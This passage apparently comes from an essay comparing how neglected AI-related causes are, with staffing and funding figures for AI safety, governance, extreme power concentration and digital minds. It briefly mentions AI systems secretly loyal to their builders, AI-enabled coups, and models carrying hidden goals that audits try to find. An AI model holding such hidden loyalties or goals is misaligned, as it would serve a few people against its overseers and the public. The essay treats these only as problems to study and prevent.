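Opposition to autocracy is also well established. Hadshar writes in *Extreme power concentration* that much of the work of governments, courts, universities and civil society helps limit ordinary concentrations of power, but that very few people work on the extreme kind that AI could make possible. A lawyer defending the independence of judges may never have considered whether a military robot could be secretly loyal to the company that built it. Forethought makes the same point about military coups carried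 out with AI.

Work on preventing power concentration also has more latent demand than most work on flourishing. Hadshar notes that almost everyone would lose if a handful of people took control, including most of those who are powerful today. In that respect, preventing a takeover by people is much like preventing extinction. Forethought's argument from missing demand is therefore much stronger for the treatment of digital minds or the use of distant solar systems than for power concentration. But people may not see the danger of a takeover in time, particularly if those gaining power control the AI systems that everyone relies on for information.

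Hadshar thinks that for now most people should keep the risk in mind in their existing jobs rather than start working on it directly. Publicity could give ambitious people ideas or set off a scramble for power, and stronger government oversight of developers could make it easier for officials to seize control themselves. The field may therefore have little room for newcomers who lack good judgement, even if it is neglected.

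### Where strong incentives leave work undone

Some work on controlling AI can be neglected too, despite these incentives. A developer has strong reasons to stop its agent from deleting a customer's files, and much weaker ones to prevent a disaster whose victims could never collect damages. Both count as control of AI, so heavy spending on the first can hide a shortage of work on the second. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports the view of Stuart Russell, a prominent professor of AI, that safe systems are possible but won't arrive without regulation. He says companies would have to make AI "millions of times safer" to match the low risks that people accept from nuclear reactors, but no customer is asking for that much safety.

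The $1 trillion latent demand figure also shows how neglected survival is. If the roughly 1,100 people in the 2025 estimate of AI safety staff cost $300,000 each per year, they would cost $330 million in total, about 0.03% of that figure. The estimate leaves out many people, but even ten times the sum would be only 0.3%. Forethought calls the risk of catastrophe extremely neglected, but claims that flourishing is even more neglected.

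A newcomer can do more good by working on a large problem than on a smaller one that is more neglected, in the sense that fewer people work on it. Suppose 1,000 people work on a problem that does 100 units of harm, 30 people work on one that does two units, and doubling the number of people on either would remove a tenth of its harm. Another 1,000 people would remove 10 units of harm from the larger problem, or 0.01 units per person. Another 30 would remove 0.2 units from the smaller one, or about 0.007 units per person.

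Some work helps both to keep AI systems controllable and to prevent concentration of power. An audit that searches a model for hidden goals can find goals that an executive planted as well as goals that arose by accident. Alignment researchers who build better audits may do as much to prevent a coup as people who work on power concentration directly, provided developers let outsiders use these audits on their models.

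### People and money

The available figures come from different years and use different definitions, so they give only a rough comparison:

| Field | People | Funding on record | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | About 600 in 2025 | Over $30 million in commitments to one nonprofit in 2025 | About 2,300 |
| AI governance and advocacy | About 500 in 2025 | No total | 26 |
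| Extreme power concentration through AI | A few dozen in 2025, fewer full time | One public grant programme of $4 million | No separate count |
| Digital minds | Perhaps a few dozen in 2024 | Several fellowships and grants, no total | 2 |

The nonprofit in the first row is the research group FAR.AI, which announced the funding in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The amount is more than seven times the total public grants Hadshar could find for the whole field of power concentration by September 2025, though she knew that more was available privately. Another article, also called *Extreme power concentration*, names only three groups that do most of the work, and its author belongs to one of them. Some of the people in the third row probably also appear in the second.

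If a few dozen means about 40, AI safety as a whole has about 27 times as many people as either of the two smallest fields, which is within Forethought's guess of 10 to 100 times. The true gap is probably larger, because the staff estimate includes only 85 technical researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined and leaves out most of the engineers who train models to follow instructions. But if every judge, election monitor and anti-poverty worker counts as working on the quality of the future, survival is far more neglected. The comparison supports moving people into specific problems such as secret loyalties or the welfare of AI systems, but it doesn't show that flourishing as a whole lacks workers.

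Funding is even harder to compare. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety. It gave away about $1 billion across all causes in 2025, but *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* could not determine how much of that went to AI safety because some grants are private.

Work on digital minds has begun to attract funding. In 2025, three funders set up the Digital Sentience Consortium, which pays for research fellowships, applied projects and help for people changing careers, according to *Digital Minds in 2025*. The same review reports that Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Coefficient's giving, now appears open to supporting such work, and that the Astera Institute plans to spend over $600 million in ten years on research into how the brain produces conscious experience and intelligence. Astera's research could help scientists judge whether an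 AI feels anything, but it is neuroscience, and counting it as work on digital minds would greatly overstate the field's funding.

In *Digital minds governance* (2026), a set of expert interviews, everyone who discussed research funding wanted more of it. People in any field tend to want more funding, so this is weak evidence that digital minds deserve the money more than something else does.

Anthropic's success could change all these figures. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion at the price set for the November 2026 share sale, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. A thousandth of the founders' pledge would be $112 million, or 28 times the public grant programme for power concentration. In a few years, a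 field that is badly short of money today might have more than it could spend well, and would then mainly need trained people.

Work on the quality of the future might also get nothing. As Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, the pledges are voluntary, revocable, and worth only as much as the shares. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and Pollard finds that the donors' priorities are still uncertain. Charities working on global health and animal welfare are already hoping for some of the money.

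Donations funded by Anthropic shares create a conflict of interest for research on power concentration, because part of that research looks for ways to limit people like the donors. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, reports that Coefficient handled a related conflict by directing an investment to the Against Malaria Foundation, which kept its AI policy funding independent of any financial interest in the companies affected. A group studying how to stop an AI company's founders from seizing power would need similar distance from Anthropic's shares, so one of the smallest fields would lose its easiest source of new money.
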